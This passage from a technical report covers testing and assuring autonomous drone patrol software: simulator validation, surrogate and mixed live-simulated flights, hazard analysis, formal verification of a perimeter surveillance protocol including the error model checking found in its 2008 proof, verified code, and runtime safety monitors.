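Let *s* be the rate at which the play fails in simulation, and let *d* be the rate at which a real run fails after the simulator predicted success. The simulator either predicts or misses each real failure, so the real failure rate is at most *s* + *d*. A million simulated runs without a failure put *s* below about 3 in a million, but only live runs can measure *d*. If testers fly 30 patrols under conditions chosen at random from those met in service, and all succeed as predicted, *d* could still be as high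 as 9.5 percent. Those 30 flights would put the same bound on the real failure rate without a simulator.

To rely on a simulator in conditions that haven't been flight-tested, its users have to argue that it is accurate there. The argument is strong for an aircraft in steady wind, because the equations are well understood, and a model that matches flights at 5 and 10 meters per second will probably be right at 8. It is much weaker for a camera system facing headlights in the rain, or for the behavior of an intruder.

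To validate a simulator, testers decide which outputs the play's guarantees depend on, run the same scenarios in the simulator and in the air, and compare the results. According to Jordan and Sparrow, department rules require verification and validation of models and data, followed by accreditation, which is an official decision that a model is good enough for a particular use. A simulator accredited for checking lap times may therefore be unsuitable for checking cameras.

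The Department of Defense guidebook says to compare the spread of the results as well as their average. Suppose the simulator predicts that aircraft will stay 60 meters inside the zone limit on average, with a standard deviation of 10 meters. In ten test flights, the average is 58 meters and the standard deviation is 20. The averages nearly agree, but if the distances follow a bell curve, the chance of crossing the limit is about one in a billion based on the simulator and about 1 in 540 based on the flights. The second figure is also uncertain, because ten flights narrow the standard deviation only to between about 14 and 37 meters, which puts the chance of crossing anywhere from about 1 in 80,000 to 1 in 18.

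In the guidebook's scheme, testing should alternate between large batches of fast, simple simulations and a few accurate, expensive tests. Testers use the simulations to discard uninformative conditions, then check the rest with the expensive tests. When the two disagree, the fault usually lies in the models or assumptions behind the simulations, so the team repairs the model and runs the batch again. Scenarios near a predicted boundary are a good choice for the expensive tests because a small error in the model will show up there as a pass that should have been a failure.

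The most dangerous errors are those the simulator shares with the play. If both assume flat ground, as the planner for the perimeter play does, even a million runs will not reveal the stretch of fence that the camera misses. The guidebook recommends government-owned simulators that are independent of the developer. That helps, but two independent teams can still use the same wrong terrain map.

### Stand-ins and simulated players

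After simulation, testers can fly the software on a surrogate, a vehicle that stands in for the finished aircraft and lets them test sooner and at less risk. The Department of Defense guidebook describes a progression from a simulated aircraft to small uncrewed ones such as the TigerShark, then to the X-62A, a modified fighter, and finally to the operational aircraft. Testers could first fly the software for a play on a foam hobby plane.

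Which test results carry over from a surrogate depends on how similar the two vehicles are. A hobby plane that flies at 15 meters per second and turns at 0.5 radians per second has a turning radius of 30 meters, compared with 250 meters for the aircraft at the fence. Tests with hobby planes could show that the software divides the fence correctly, reassigns a stretch when an aircraft drops out, and alerts the operator. But a hobby plane would follow the fence's corners easily, so the tests would not reveal the larger aircraft's trouble with them.

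Live, virtual and constructive testing combines real and simulated players in one exercise. Live players are real people with real equipment, virtual players are real people operating simulated equipment, and constructive players are simulated people with simulated equipment. At the air base, one real aircraft might patrol the fence with two simulated teammates, while a guard at a simulator sends out a vehicle and a computer moves 40 intruders. The aircraft can also practice avoiding a keep-out zone that exists only in software, so a mistake is marked on a map but has no physical consequences.

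APL built TACE, a tool for such tests, for the US Air Force. ExecutiveGov reports that it sits between the autonomy software and the autopilot, tracks the commands that pass between them, and feeds back position, speed and orientation. It also includes a monitor that protects the live aircraft during the test.

Mixed tests are especially useful for plays, which are often hard to test because they involve many players. But the simulated players bypass part of the system. A simulated intruder usually reaches the aircraft as a data message, so the test shows how the software responds to a reported intruder, but not whether the camera would have detected it. Simulated teammates may also fly without the wind and radio problems that affect the real aircraft. Testers should therefore list the sensors and links each exercise actually used, and count the exercise as evidence only about those.

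Live flights remain necessary, and they can be expensive. On April 6, 2026, a YFQ-42A, General Atomics' candidate for the Collaborative Combat Aircraft program, crashed shortly after takeoff. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss. A safety review found that the autopilot had made a miscalculation involving the aircraft's weight and center of gravity, according to Defence Industry Europe's *General Atomics YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft returns to flight testing*. The company's president told Aviation Week's Trimble that engineers protect the aircraft by limiting its commands, and that scaling those limits with speed "gets really complicated".

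The fault was in two quantities that every aircraft designer calculates, not in a clever tactic. A simulator that made the same miscalculation as the autopilot would not have revealed it. The Air Force endorsed software changes and cleared the aircraft to fly again, and a senior acquisition officer defended the program's approach as "failing forward", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash*. That is a fair description of developmental testing, but repairing one known fault gives little indication of how many others remain.

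### Hazards that nobody put in the test plan

The methods described so far vary factors that somebody thought to list. System-theoretic process analysis, a hazard analysis method developed at MIT, is a way to find those factors. It treats an accident as a failure of control, which can happen even when every part works as designed. Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent. They then draw the system as a set of human and automatic controllers, showing the commands each one gives and the feedback it receives. For each command, they ask whether it could be dangerous to omit it, give it at the wrong moment or in the wrong order, continue it too long, or stop it too soon. Finally, they work out why a controller might make any of these errors.

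Bowers and Thomas (2024), in *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft*, give the example of an uncrewed aircraft landing with little fuel left. The aircraft can't directly measure the crosswind at the landing site, so its software estimates it from how much the aircraft is slipping sideways higher up. The estimate is too high, and the software aborts the landing. The operator, who has a report that the wind on the ground is fine and doesn't know why the aircraft climbed away, tells it to land again. The software aborts again, now with less fuel left. No component has failed, and tests of the software alone or the operator alone might find no fault in either.

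Their main case was a real flight in July 2023, when the Air Force's 40th Flight Test Squadron flew an XQ-58A, a large uncrewed jet, under the control of neural networks trained by reinforcement learning in simulation. The aircraft and the networks came from separate programs. The team had three layers of protection. First, the aircraft clipped extreme commands and switched the network off at speed and altitude limits. Second, the network had learned to stay within limits and could disable itself. Third, a remote pilot could take over at any time.

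The analysis came after the mandated airworthiness and safety reviews and before the flight. It took three sessions of four, five and two days, including training. The analysts assumed that the network could do anything at any moment. The Department of Defense guidebook reports that they found 50 more safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes in the flight test procedures.

Some findings concerned the protections. The aircraft clipped each command separately, so it would accept a dangerous combination of commands if each one was within limits. It also kept no history, so the network could rock the aircraft back and forth with growing force without ever exceeding a limit. Testers could not easily change the limits at which the aircraft switched the network off, so they could not test the switch-off without flying to the real limits.

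Other findings concerned the remote pilot, who had no direct sign of whether the network was flying, because the "autonomy mode" indicator could be on when the network was not in control. MIT AeroAstro's *“Safety implications of autonomous vehicles” wins Best Paper at 2023 Symposium* describes this confusion as potentially catastrophic. It adds that a scripted maneuver for handing control safely back to the pilot introduced new risks. Simulations that did not include a pilot would not have exposed the problem with the indicator, however many were run.

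Finding fifty issues after a completed safety review is striking, but the case has no comparison group. Another 11 days of conventional review with the same experts might also have found some of them. The count doesn't show how many of the fifty would have led to an accident. The method gives no probabilities, and the guidebook warns that the quality of the results varies widely with the analysts' skill. The individual findings are more persuasive than the total, because an engineer can check each one against the design. Bowers and Thomas recommend doing the analysis during design. When they did theirs, the aircraft's design was already set, and the test team had to work around some of its flaws with extra procedures.

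## What can formal verification prove about a play?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to cover the combinations of conditions that testers never reach. Engineers must first describe the play and its requirements precisely enough to reason about them.

### Turning the play into mathematics

*Formal Specification and Synthesis of Mission Plans for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (Humphrey, Wolff and Topcu, 2014) uses a transition system to model aircraft watching a road network. The system consists of a set of states, a list of which states can follow which, a starting state, a set of basic statements such as "aircraft 1 is at waypoint 3", and a record of which statements are true in each state. A run is one possible history of the mission, an endless sequence of states in which each state can follow the one before it.

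Points placed along each road, one minute's flight apart, keep the number of states finite. An aircraft flying at 90 kilometers per hour covers 1.5 kilometers in that minute. The aircraft at the air base fly at the same speed, 25 meters per second, so the base's 12-kilometer fence becomes a ring of eight points. Each aircraft can be at any of the eight points, heading either way, so it has 16 possible states. Three aircraft have 16³ = 4,096 combined states.

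The requirements go into linear temporal logic, which adds operators about time to the ordinary "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "not" (¬). The symbol □ means "now and at every later step", and ◇ means "now or at some later step". Two requirements for the perimeter play are:

□ ¬(out₁ ∨ out₂ ∨ out₃)

□◇ filmₖ, for each fence point *k* from 1 to 8.

The first formula is true if aircraft 1, 2 and 3 always stay inside their permitted zones. This is a safety property, meaning that something bad never happens. The second is true if, whatever has happened so far, a camera will still pass point *k* at some later time. This is a liveness property, meaning that something good eventually happens.

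A recording of an aircraft crossing the line is enough to refute the safety property, but no recording can refute the liveness property, because the camera might arrive after the recording stops. To refute the liveness property, someone has to find a loop of states that the team could repeat forever without filming the point.

The liveness formula is also weaker than what the base was promised, since a camera that passes once a year satisfies it. To add the ten-minute deadline, let *c*ₖ be the number of minutes since a camera last passed point *k*, and require □(*c*ₖ ≤ 10). The deadline turns the requirement into a safety property, because going more than ten minutes without a picture is now the bad event. Humphrey and colleagues expected that missions would need logics with hard time limits. *Distributed Continuous Aerial Surveillance by UAS Swarms Under Formal Mission Specifications* (2026)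 describes how to plan continuous surveillance by a drone team under a specification with time bounds, and demonstrates this in numerical simulation.

A formula can easily mean something other than what its writer intended. Suppose an operator wants the northern stretch filmed and then the southern one, and an engineer writes ◇(north ∧ ◇ south). A team that films south, then north, then south again satisfies this formula. Humphrey and colleagues rule that out by adding the clause ¬south U north ("no south until north"), where U is the "until" operator.

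The model also has to be detailed enough to make the formula a meaningful test. On the ring of eight points, the zone formula is trivially true because the model has no state in which an aircraft is off its path. A tool would report success even though the model leaves out crosswinds. To get a useful answer, an engineer would have to add states for sideways drift and rules for how the wind causes it.

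### Three ways to prove a requirement

Model checking is an automatic search through the states of a model for a violation of a stated property. In the simplest version, the program begins at the starting state, follows every permitted step, and records each state it visits. If it reaches a state that violates the property, it prints the path that led there, which engineers call a counterexample. If it visits every reachable state without finding a violation, the property holds for the whole model.

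The difficulty is the number of states. To check the ten-minute deadline, each fence point needs a clock with 12 values, from 0 to 10 minutes and "more than 10". Eight such clocks multiply the 4,096 states by 12⁸, giving about 1.8 trillion. An engineer can instead check one fence point at a time, which takes eight searches of at most 49,152 states each. This works because the promise about the whole fence consists of eight promises about separate points. Much of the skill in model checking is finding reductions like this one.

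A model checker's running time is hard to predict. Humphrey and colleagues used one to find paths that would bring four aircraft to one point at the same time from different sides, without any two sharing a position on the way. One search algorithm took 10.5 seconds on a grid of 16 cells and 492 seconds on a grid of 25. A second algorithm took less than 0.3 seconds on either grid, but it was slower than the first when they dropped the rule against sharing positions.

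Some model checkers also calculate probabilities. *Model Checking and the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Webster, Fisher and colleagues, 2011) modeled an uncrewed aircraft's decision logic with guidance from BAE Systems and checked it against three of the UK's Rules of the Air, including the rule that an aircraft must turn right when another approaches head-on. The model always obeyed this rule with a perfect sensor, but on only 87 percent of runs with a sensor that detected 95 percent of approaching aircraft. The figure is presumably below 95 percent because the rule has to hold throughout a run, and some runs include several encounters. Three encounters at 95 percent each would give about 86 percent.

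The team also introduced a programming error that gave collision avoidance no priority over following the route, so the simulated aircraft would turn right to avoid the other one, then left to get back on course. The model checker found the error. Later the team refined the aircraft's behavior so that it would turn left if the other aircraft was clearly turning left too. That broke the rule as written, and they had to rewrite the formula to allow what a sensible pilot would do.

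Theorem proving means building a mathematical proof and having a computer check that each step follows logically. People have traditionally supplied the proof strategy. Unlike a search through the states of one particular team, a proof can cover teams of any size.

Either method can prove a property of a model that doesn't match the aircraft's software, in which case the proof may not hold for the software. Webster and colleagues warn of this risk with existing software, because someone has to write the model separately. Proofs about code avoid the problem by treating the program itself as the mathematical object.

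| Method | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Model checking | Every run of a model, usually with a fixed number of vehicles | Larger teams, and anything missing from the model |
| Theorem proving | Every team size, if the proof is general | Anything missing from the model |
| Proof about code | Every permitted input to one program | Requirements nobody wrote down, other programs, and the aircraft |

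### A perimeter protocol with a flawed proof

A real perimeter play has undergone most of this process. *Decentralized Perimeter Surveillance Using a Team of UAVs* (Kingston, Beard and Holt, 2008) describes how a team can divide up a perimeter without a central controller, even if the perimeter changes length and aircraft join or leave. The method, called the Decentralized Perimeter Surveillance System (DPSS), needs only short-range radio.

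The protocol is for a line with two ends, so suppose that the 12 kilometers of fence run along one side of the base instead of around it. Each aircraft stores four beliefs, any of which may be wrong: the position *a* of the left end, the number *ℓ* of aircraft to its left, the position *b* of the right end, and the number *m* of aircraft to its right. It calculates that its own stretch has length

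*I* = (*b* − *a*)/(*ℓ* + *m* + 1)

and begins at *a* + *ℓI*. It then flies in one direction until one of three things happens:

1. It reaches an end of the fence. It corrects its beliefs about that end and turns around.
2. It meets a neighbor. The left aircraft copies the right one's beliefs about the right end, adding one to the count of aircraft, and the right one does the same for the left end. They now agree on where their stretches meet, and fly there together.
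3. They reach that boundary. They split up, and each flies into its own stretch.

The team has settled once every aircraft has correct information and is flying back and forth along its own stretch, meeting its neighbors at the boundaries. Let *T* be the time one aircraft takes to fly the whole line, which is 8 minutes here. The 2008 paper claimed that the team settles within 5*T*, or 40 minutes, with 3*T* for every aircraft to get correct information and another 2*T* for the team to fall into the pattern.

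The ten-minute guarantee holds only after the team has settled. If all three aircraft set off from the left end together, fly to the right end and come back, the left end goes unwatched for up to 2*T*, or 16 minutes. Each time the fence changes or an aircraft leaves, the team may have to settle again.

The argument for 3*T* assumed what looked like the worst case. All the aircraft start near the left end, so none reaches the right end until time *T*. Information about the right end then spreads quickly through the group, and they all fly back. Some aircraft turn around just before the left end because they have the wrong location for it. Information from the left end then takes one more trip along the fence to reach the last aircraft, for a total of 3*T*.

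The paper included simulations and hardware results along with the proof. It had close to 200 citations by the time anyone found the error (Greve, Davis and Humphrey, 2022, *A Mechanized Proof of Bounded Convergence Time*).

### How the model checker refuted it

In 2019, a team that included Kingston modeled the protocol in AGREE, a model checker that treats positions as real numbers instead of dividing the fence into points. In the model, each aircraft has a contract stating what it assumes and guarantees, and time jumps from one event to the next, such as a meeting or an arrival at an end. To prove a claim, AGREE must show that it holds for the first few events, and that whenever it has held for that many events in a row, it also holds at the next one. Meanwhile, AGREE searches for a sequence of events that breaks the claim.

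For three aircraft, it found sequences in which correct information took longer than 3*T* to spread. The original argument had allowed for aircraft turning back just short of one end of the fence, but this can happen at both ends. Suppose the middle aircraft has the correct values for the fence's end (12 kilometers) and for its neighbors (one on each side), but has the fence starting at −5.9 kilometers instead of 0. It calculates that its own stretch is 17.9/3 ≈ 5.97 kilometers long and starts at about 0.07 kilometers. It therefore turns around 70 meters short of the fence's real start and never corrects the error.

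One of the shorter counterexamples takes 3.0129*T*. At the start, aircraft 1 is at the left end, heading right, and aircraft 2 and 3 are near the 10-kilometer mark, heading left. All the times but the last are approximate:

| Minutes | What happens |
|---|---|
| 3:20 | Aircraft 1 and 2 meet near the middle and fly left, toward what they think is their boundary |
| 6:40 | They split just short of the left end. Aircraft 1 flies on and finds the end, but aircraft 2 turns back, then meets aircraft 3 and flies right with it |
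| 14:40 | Aircraft 2 and 3 split just short of the right end. Aircraft 3 finds the end, but aircraft 2 turns back again, then meets aircraft 1 and learns about the left end |
| 18:40 | Aircraft 1 and 2 split near the middle, still wrong about the right end. Aircraft 2 then meets aircraft 3, and both now have correct information |
| 20:00 | Aircraft 2 and 3 split at their true boundary, and aircraft 2 heads left |
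| 24:06 | Aircraft 1 and 2 meet, and aircraft 1 finally learns about the right end |

This run exceeds the claimed limit of 24 minutes by six seconds. Other counterexamples took up to 3.5*T*, or 28 minutes. Random simulations would be unlikely to find such cases, because the aircraft's false beliefs have to place the boundaries just inside both ends. But these cases could occur in service if the perimeter suddenly shrank, leaving every aircraft with outdated beliefs about where it ends.

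### What survived

The overall claim held up better than the lemma. AGREE proved that teams of up to three aircraft settle within 5*T*, and in fact within 4⅓*T*. The analysis for three took 18 days on a machine with 80 cores, although slides by Greve and colleagues give 1 to 11 days. The simpler version of the protocol, in which every aircraft starts with correct information, was easier to check. A laptop checked four aircraft in under ten minutes and five overnight, but six took about 20 days on 40 cores.

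For the general version, the team also had to limit the number of neighbors that an aircraft could believe it had on each side. With a limit of 3, the team found using AGREE that correct information always spread within 3⅓*T*. The figure rose to 3⅔*T* when the limit was 20. It therefore depended partly on a setting in the model, and the team did not treat 3⅔*T* as final.

Two mathematicians then worked on the problem by hand. Avigad and van Doorn (2020), in *Progress on a perimeter surveillance problem*, constructed worse cases for larger teams and found a proof for the simpler version. With *n* as the number of aircraft, the three claims of 2008 stand as follows:

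| Claim | What later work found |
|---|---|
| Information is correct within 3*T* | False for three or more aircraft. It can take almost 4*T* − *T*/*n* |
| The team then settles within 2*T* | True for any number of aircraft, with an exact limit of 2*T* − *T*/*n* |
| The team settles within 5*T* overall | Proved for up to three aircraft, within the limit on beliefs. Larger teams can take almost 5*T* − 3*T*/*n*, and no proof rules out more |

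For ten aircraft, the worst known cases are close to 3.9*T* for correct information and 4.7*T* for settling. The 5*T* claim may therefore be true for every team, but an undiscovered case with a slightly longer settling time could disprove it.

The proof for the simpler version shows what theorem proving adds. Say that an aircraft is left-settled if it will never again stray to the left of its own stretch. Aircraft 1 always is, because the end of the fence stops it. All pairs of neighbors meet within time *T*, since two neighbors together fly at most twice the length of the fence before they meet. After that, whenever an aircraft is left-settled, its right neighbor becomes left-settled within the time it takes to fly one stretch, *T*/*n*. The property passes along the team in *n* − 1 steps, so everyone is left-settled by

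*T* + (*n* − 1)*T*/*n* = 2*T* − *T*/*n*.

The same argument in the other direction covers straying to the right. The limit for three aircraft is 13 minutes 20 seconds, and the argument is no harder for 300.

Avigad and van Doorn found this argument by simplifying a longer one, then discovered that the longer one was wrong. Two arguments about the same protocol had now proved faulty, so it made sense to have a computer check the new one. Greve and colleagues did this in 2022 with a theorem prover called ACL2. Their proof covers any number of aircraft. It is about 11,000 lines long, and a laptop checks it in about 30 minutes. That is far less than the 20 days of computing for six aircraft, but it doesn't include the work of finding and writing the proof.

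Using the computer, they also had to deal with details that a human reader would pass over. For example, an aircraft that turns instantly is flying both left and right at the moment it turns, so "moving left" can be both true and false. One assumption, that the aircraft cannot make infinitely many turns in a finite time, remains unchecked. This gap is small because Avigad and van Doorn give a short argument for the assumption by hand. A larger gap is the general version of the protocol, which Greve and colleagues left for future work.

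Writing the models also exposed a gap in the 2008 description, which does not cover what happens when three or more aircraft meet. Such meetings were common in the original simulations, where the group flew to the nearest boundary and split into smaller groups. Under the 2019 team's simpler rule, aircraft 3 leaves at once if the meeting is to the left of its stretch, and otherwise all three fly to its boundary first. AGREE therefore verified a slightly different protocol from the one the original team simulated. Avigad and van Doorn suggest that the strongest proof would let the middle aircraft go with either neighbor, which would cover both choices.

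### Proving the code

Even a complete proof of DPSS would not show that programmers had implemented it correctly. Aiello, Dross and colleagues (2019) addressed part of that problem in *Practical Application of SPARK to OpenUxAS*. OpenUxAS is the Air Force Research Laboratory's software for planning routes such as those along the fence. SPARK is a programming language with tools for proving that a program meets its specification. It leaves out features that are hard to reason about, such as pointers, which let different parts of a program change the same data.

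The team rewrote the service that checks each mission request before the rest of the system acts on it. If a request names an operating region, the service must already know that region and every keep-in and keep-out zone attached to it. Similar rules apply to vehicles and tasks. The team proved that the new code accepts a request exactly when these conditions hold. If an operator called the perimeter play with a keep-out zone that nobody had loaded, the operator would get an error message and no aircraft would take off.

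The online description of the service was too vague to use as a specification, so they worked out what the service was meant to do from the original code and its comments, then asked the people responsible to confirm it. While doing this they found a bug. The code was supposed to look for matches between two lists, but it compared one list with itself.

About 200 lines of the original code became about 410. Around 250 of these are functional code, and most of the rest guide the proof. Some properties remained unproved, including that a long error message cannot overflow the space set aside for it. The proof covers only the checking function of one service. It guarantees that a keep-out zone exists in the system before planning starts, but not that the planner routes aircraft around it or that an aircraft stays out of it in a crosswind.

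### Cheaper proofs, same specifications

Expert labor has been the main cost of proofs like these, and AI is quickly reducing the amount needed. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan (2026) tested an agent running Claude Opus 4.7 on Iris, a framework for reasoning about programs that do several things at once. Without human help, the agent proved all 4,257 lemmas in Iris's four core modules and another 217 about standard libraries for the Rust programming language. The theorem prover checked each proof, so nobody had to trust the AI's reasoning. By October, *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) reported a system that scored so close to the maximum on existing benchmarks that its developers had to build a harder one.

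*Agentic Model Checking* (2026) uses AI agents to break a large program into pieces and choose which properties to check in each, then runs a conventional model checker on them. This method found bugs in real device drivers that were too large to check whole. The limits of three and six aircraft in the DPSS work are therefore weak evidence of what is possible now. An upper bound on settling time for the general protocol looks like a good target for these systems, though nobody appears to have published one.

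AI can also write the models. *PAT-Agent* (2025) turned plain-language descriptions of 40 systems into models that passed all their checks. Prompting a language model directly succeeded for only 37.5 to 52.5 percent of the systems. But passing the checks shows only that the model has the stated properties. If the AI misread the description, the model and the properties may be wrong in the same way.

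*FCP* (2026) provides evidence that such shared misreadings happen. When two AI translators turned the same requirements into formal statements, they agreed on a wrong reading in three tasks. Disagreement was much more informative. In a set of hardware requirements, all 45 disagreements between translators pointed to real errors. This suggests checking any new play by having several systems formalize its description separately and looking at where they differ, which takes little effort. For DPSS, the systems might well have made different choices about what three aircraft do when they meet. A person would still have to decide which choice the operator wanted.

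### Which assumptions a real aircraft breaks

The DPSS proofs assume that all aircraft fly at the same speed, turn instantly, and exchange information only when they are in the same place. Real aircraft violate all three assumptions, and the consequences differ greatly depending on which one is violated.

An aircraft turning at 0.1 radians per second needs π/0.1, or about 31 seconds, to reverse direction. In the counterexample, aircraft 2 reverses four times, which adds about two minutes to the original 24. Once the team has settled, each aircraft reverses twice per round trip of its stretch, so a trip that took 320 seconds in the model takes about 383. The ten-minute guarantee still holds by a wide margin.

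If the aircraft fly at unequal speeds, the theorem's conclusion that they stay within their own stretches is false. Suppose aircraft 2 flies at 24 meters per second and the others at 25. Aircraft 1 and 2 leave their shared boundary together, and each flies to the far end of its own stretch and back. Aircraft 1 returns after 320 seconds, 13 seconds before aircraft 2. Under the protocol, it keeps going until it meets aircraft 2, about 160 meters inside aircraft 2's stretch. This happens on every round trip. The fence is still filmed often enough, which is a weaker property than the one proved but is all the team needed.

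A steady wind has a similar effect on *T*. In a wind of 10 meters per second along the fence, an aircraft takes 800 seconds to fly the whole length in one direction and 343 seconds in the other. Someone must then decide which *T* the limit of 5*T* refers to, and prove the result again for aircraft whose speed depends on their direction.

Radio failure is more serious. Two aircraft flying toward each other close the distance at 50 meters per second. With a radio range of 500 meters, they are in range for 20 seconds as they approach and pass. If an enemy jams the radio for those 20 seconds, the aircraft may pass each other without exchanging anything or turning around. Every proof relies on the aircraft staying in order along the fence, so none of the results applies after they pass. The team might not recover even when the jamming stops.

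The theorems also assume that the fence and the team stay fixed while the team settles. Three aircraft can take almost 4*T*, or 32 minutes, to settle. If one of them leaves to refuel or comes back every half hour, no proof guarantees that the team ever settles, though from most starting positions it should settle much sooner.

One remedy is to include the imperfections in the theorem as error margins. *Decentralised Drone Swarm Formation under Silent Failures with ACO Pheromone Claims* (2026) proves that drones will keep a minimum distance apart even when some fail, others join, and a bounded disturbance affects each drone's motion. The proof assumes that drones sense positions exactly, but the paper explains that a limit on sensing error could be added to the same margin. Engineers could then measure the error in flight to check whether it stays within the limit.

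Another approach is to model the motion in more detail. A hybrid system combines discrete decisions, such as turning around, with continuous motion. *Robot Swarms as Hybrid Systems* (2022) applied this approach to a group of robots synchronizing their clocks. The number of cases grew so quickly that proving synchronization from a realistic range of starting conditions remained a large problem, even after several improvements to the method.

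*Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* (2026) surveyed 330 recent papers on swarm control, verification and task management. Only 8 percent included any outdoor experiments, and only 1 percent involved swarms of more than three aircraft. The paper also reports 140 outdoor flights of its own system. During each flight, the aircraft calculated where they and their neighbors could go next and checked for possible collisions, allowing for measured computing and network delays. The calculation starts from the aircraft's current state, so a designer does not have to predict the whole flight correctly in advance.

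## How does a runtime monitor keep a play within limits?

A runtime monitor checks several times a second whether a simple maneuver could still keep the aircraft within its limits. When that is about to become impossible, the monitor takes control away from the play. Engineers call this arrangement runtime assurance. Its task is narrower than that of a proof completed before takeoff, which has to cover every flight the aircraft might make.

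### The parts of the architecture

The best-known form of runtime assurance is the Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first proposed it to test new controllers on safety-critical systems. The main industry standard, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021), divides the architecture into five parts.

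Suppose the air base adds a multirotor to its patrol. It can stop and hover, and it must not cross the fence because a public road runs along the other side.

| Part | Its job on the multirotor | Trusted? |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted function | The play's software, which decides where to fly | No |
| Input manager | Checks position and speed readings before the other trusted parts use them | Yes |
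| Monitor | Tests whether the multirotor can still stop before the fence | Yes |
| Switch | Passes exactly one source of commands to the autopilot | Yes |
| Recovery controller | Brakes to a hover | Yes |

The input manager compares readings with what is physically possible. If the multirotor's top speed is 20 meters per second and position readings arrive ten times a second, two successive positions can be at most 2 meters apart. A jump of 80 meters must be an error, so the input manager rejects it.

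The monitor also needs inputs that don't depend on the play. If the play's camera software estimated the multirotor's position and the monitor used that estimate, one error could mislead both. In *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023), Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues warn against feeding a monitor data that the untrusted software has already processed. If the monitor used such data, engineers would have to assure the processing as rigorously as the monitor itself.

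### What still needs proof

The trusted parts have to work whatever command the play issues, so engineers don't need to prove that the play never heads for the fence. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022) point out in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that the safety proof gets no harder as the untrusted controller becomes more complex, and that engineers don't have to repeat it when someone changes that controller. This is a large advantage for a library whose plays change every few months. But the proof covers only the monitored limits, so a multirotor could satisfy all of them and still fail its task, for example by hovering over the parking lot all night.

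With a runtime monitor, assurance depends more on the trusted parts than on the play. Engineers must show that the inputs are accurate enough, that the monitor acts in time, and that the recovery controller works from every state in which it might take over. They must also show that a fault in the play cannot disable the monitor. If both run on one processor, for example, a play that uses too much computing time could delay the monitor.

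It is less clear how much assurance the play itself still needs. Civil aviation grades the rigor of development from level A, the strictest, to level E. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain in *ASTM F3269* that the hazards of the untrusted function determine the level the trusted parts need. F3269 does not require the untrusted function to have been assured by accepted aviation methods. But Fenn and colleagues argue that if the trusted parts need level A, current development processes still require at least level C for an AI function, and there is no agreed way to demonstrate level C for machine learning. Hobbs and colleagues also say that runtime assurance does not remove the need for some confidence in the primary controller.

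A monitor also adds parts that can fail and gives an attacker more to target. Hobbs and colleagues advise against using one where a simple controller would be enough, or where engineers can verify the controller exhaustively. A small play such as Orbit may be such a case.

### Why "not yet over the limit" is the wrong test

Let *d* be the multirotor's distance from the fence and *v* its speed toward it. The limit is *d* ≥ 0, and the states that satisfy it make up the constraint set. A multirotor 5 meters from the fence and moving toward it at 20 meters per second is in this set, but no command can stop it in time. A monitor that waited for *d* to reach zero would act too late to prevent the violation.

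The monitor needs a safe set, a set of states from which the vehicle can always be kept within its limits. The mathematical property behind this is forward invariance. A set is forward invariant under a controller if a vehicle that starts inside the set, and follows that controller, never leaves it. Writing *x* for the vehicle's state, *C*_A for the constraint set and *C*_S for the safe set, the requirement is:

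if *x*(*t*₀) is in *C*_S, then *x*(*t*) is in *C*_S for every later time *t*, and all of *C*_S lies inside *C*_A.

The safe set depends on the recovery controller. Weaker brakes make it smaller, even if the fence stays where it is.

Suppose the multirotor can brake at 4 meters per second squared. From speed *v*, it needs *v*²/(2 × 4) = *v*²/8 meters to stop, which is 50 meters at 20 meters per second. While it moves toward the fence, the safe set therefore consists of the states in which

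*h* = *d* − *v*²/8

is zero or more. To see that this set is forward invariant, consider what happens under full braking. The distance *d* shrinks at a rate of *v*. The stopping distance *v*²/8 also shrinks at a rate of *v*, since (2*v* × 4)/8 = *v*. The two changes cancel, so *h* stays constant until the multirotor stops, and it never becomes negative.

Real systems also take time to react. If half a second passes between a measurement and the start of braking, the multirotor covers another 10 meters, so the monitor must act 60 meters before the fence.

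The 60-meter figure holds only if its assumptions do. If a worn battery reduces braking to 3 meters per second squared, the multirotor will still be moving at 10 meters per second when it reaches the fence. The figure also assumes that the multirotor cannot exceed 20 meters per second. Without a speed limit, the play might be accelerating the multirotor toward the fence at 4 meters per second squared when the half second begins. The multirotor would then cover 10.5 meters, reach 22 meters per second and need another 60.5 meters to stop, for a total of 71 meters. Since the play is untrusted, the designer must either use the larger figure or have trusted software enforce the speed limit.

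### Simulating the recovery in advance

Wind, drag and irregular boundaries soon make it impractical to write the safe set as a formula. The monitor can instead simulate the recovery maneuver during flight. At each check, it does the following:

1. It takes the play's latest command and predicts the vehicle's state one step later.
2. From that state, it simulates the recovery maneuver, which for the multirotor means braking to a hover.
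3. It checks that the simulated path stays within the limits and ends in a state that the vehicle can hold indefinitely.
4. If the path passes, the play's command goes through. Otherwise, the recovery controller takes over.

Let φ(*t*; *x*) be the state after *t* seconds of recovery from state *x*, let *T* be the length of the simulation, and let *C*_b be the set of final states that the vehicle can hold. The procedure defines a safe set without ever drawing its boundary:

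*C*_S = all *x* for which φ(*t*; *x*) is in *C*_A from *t* = 0 to *T*, and φ(*T*; *x*) is in *C*_b.

The monitor allows a command only after finding a complete escape maneuver from the state the command leads to. If the next command fails the check, the vehicle can still carry out that maneuver. Simulating a few seconds ahead can therefore guarantee that the vehicle stays within limits indefinitely, provided it can hold the state in which the maneuver ends.

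Hobbs and colleagues conclude from this that recovery-planning software doesn't have to succeed every time, because the vehicle can follow the last path that passed the check. Even a neural network could propose recovery paths, as long as trusted software checks each one.

The guarantee depends on an accurate simulation, and accuracy tends to fall as the simulated maneuver gets longer. The simulation also checks only a limited number of points along the path. At 20 meters per second, points checked every tenth of a second are 2 meters apart, so the simulation could miss a thin mast between them. Designers can reduce this risk with closer points or wider margins. They can also shorten the simulation by calculating a larger set of safe final states before the flight.

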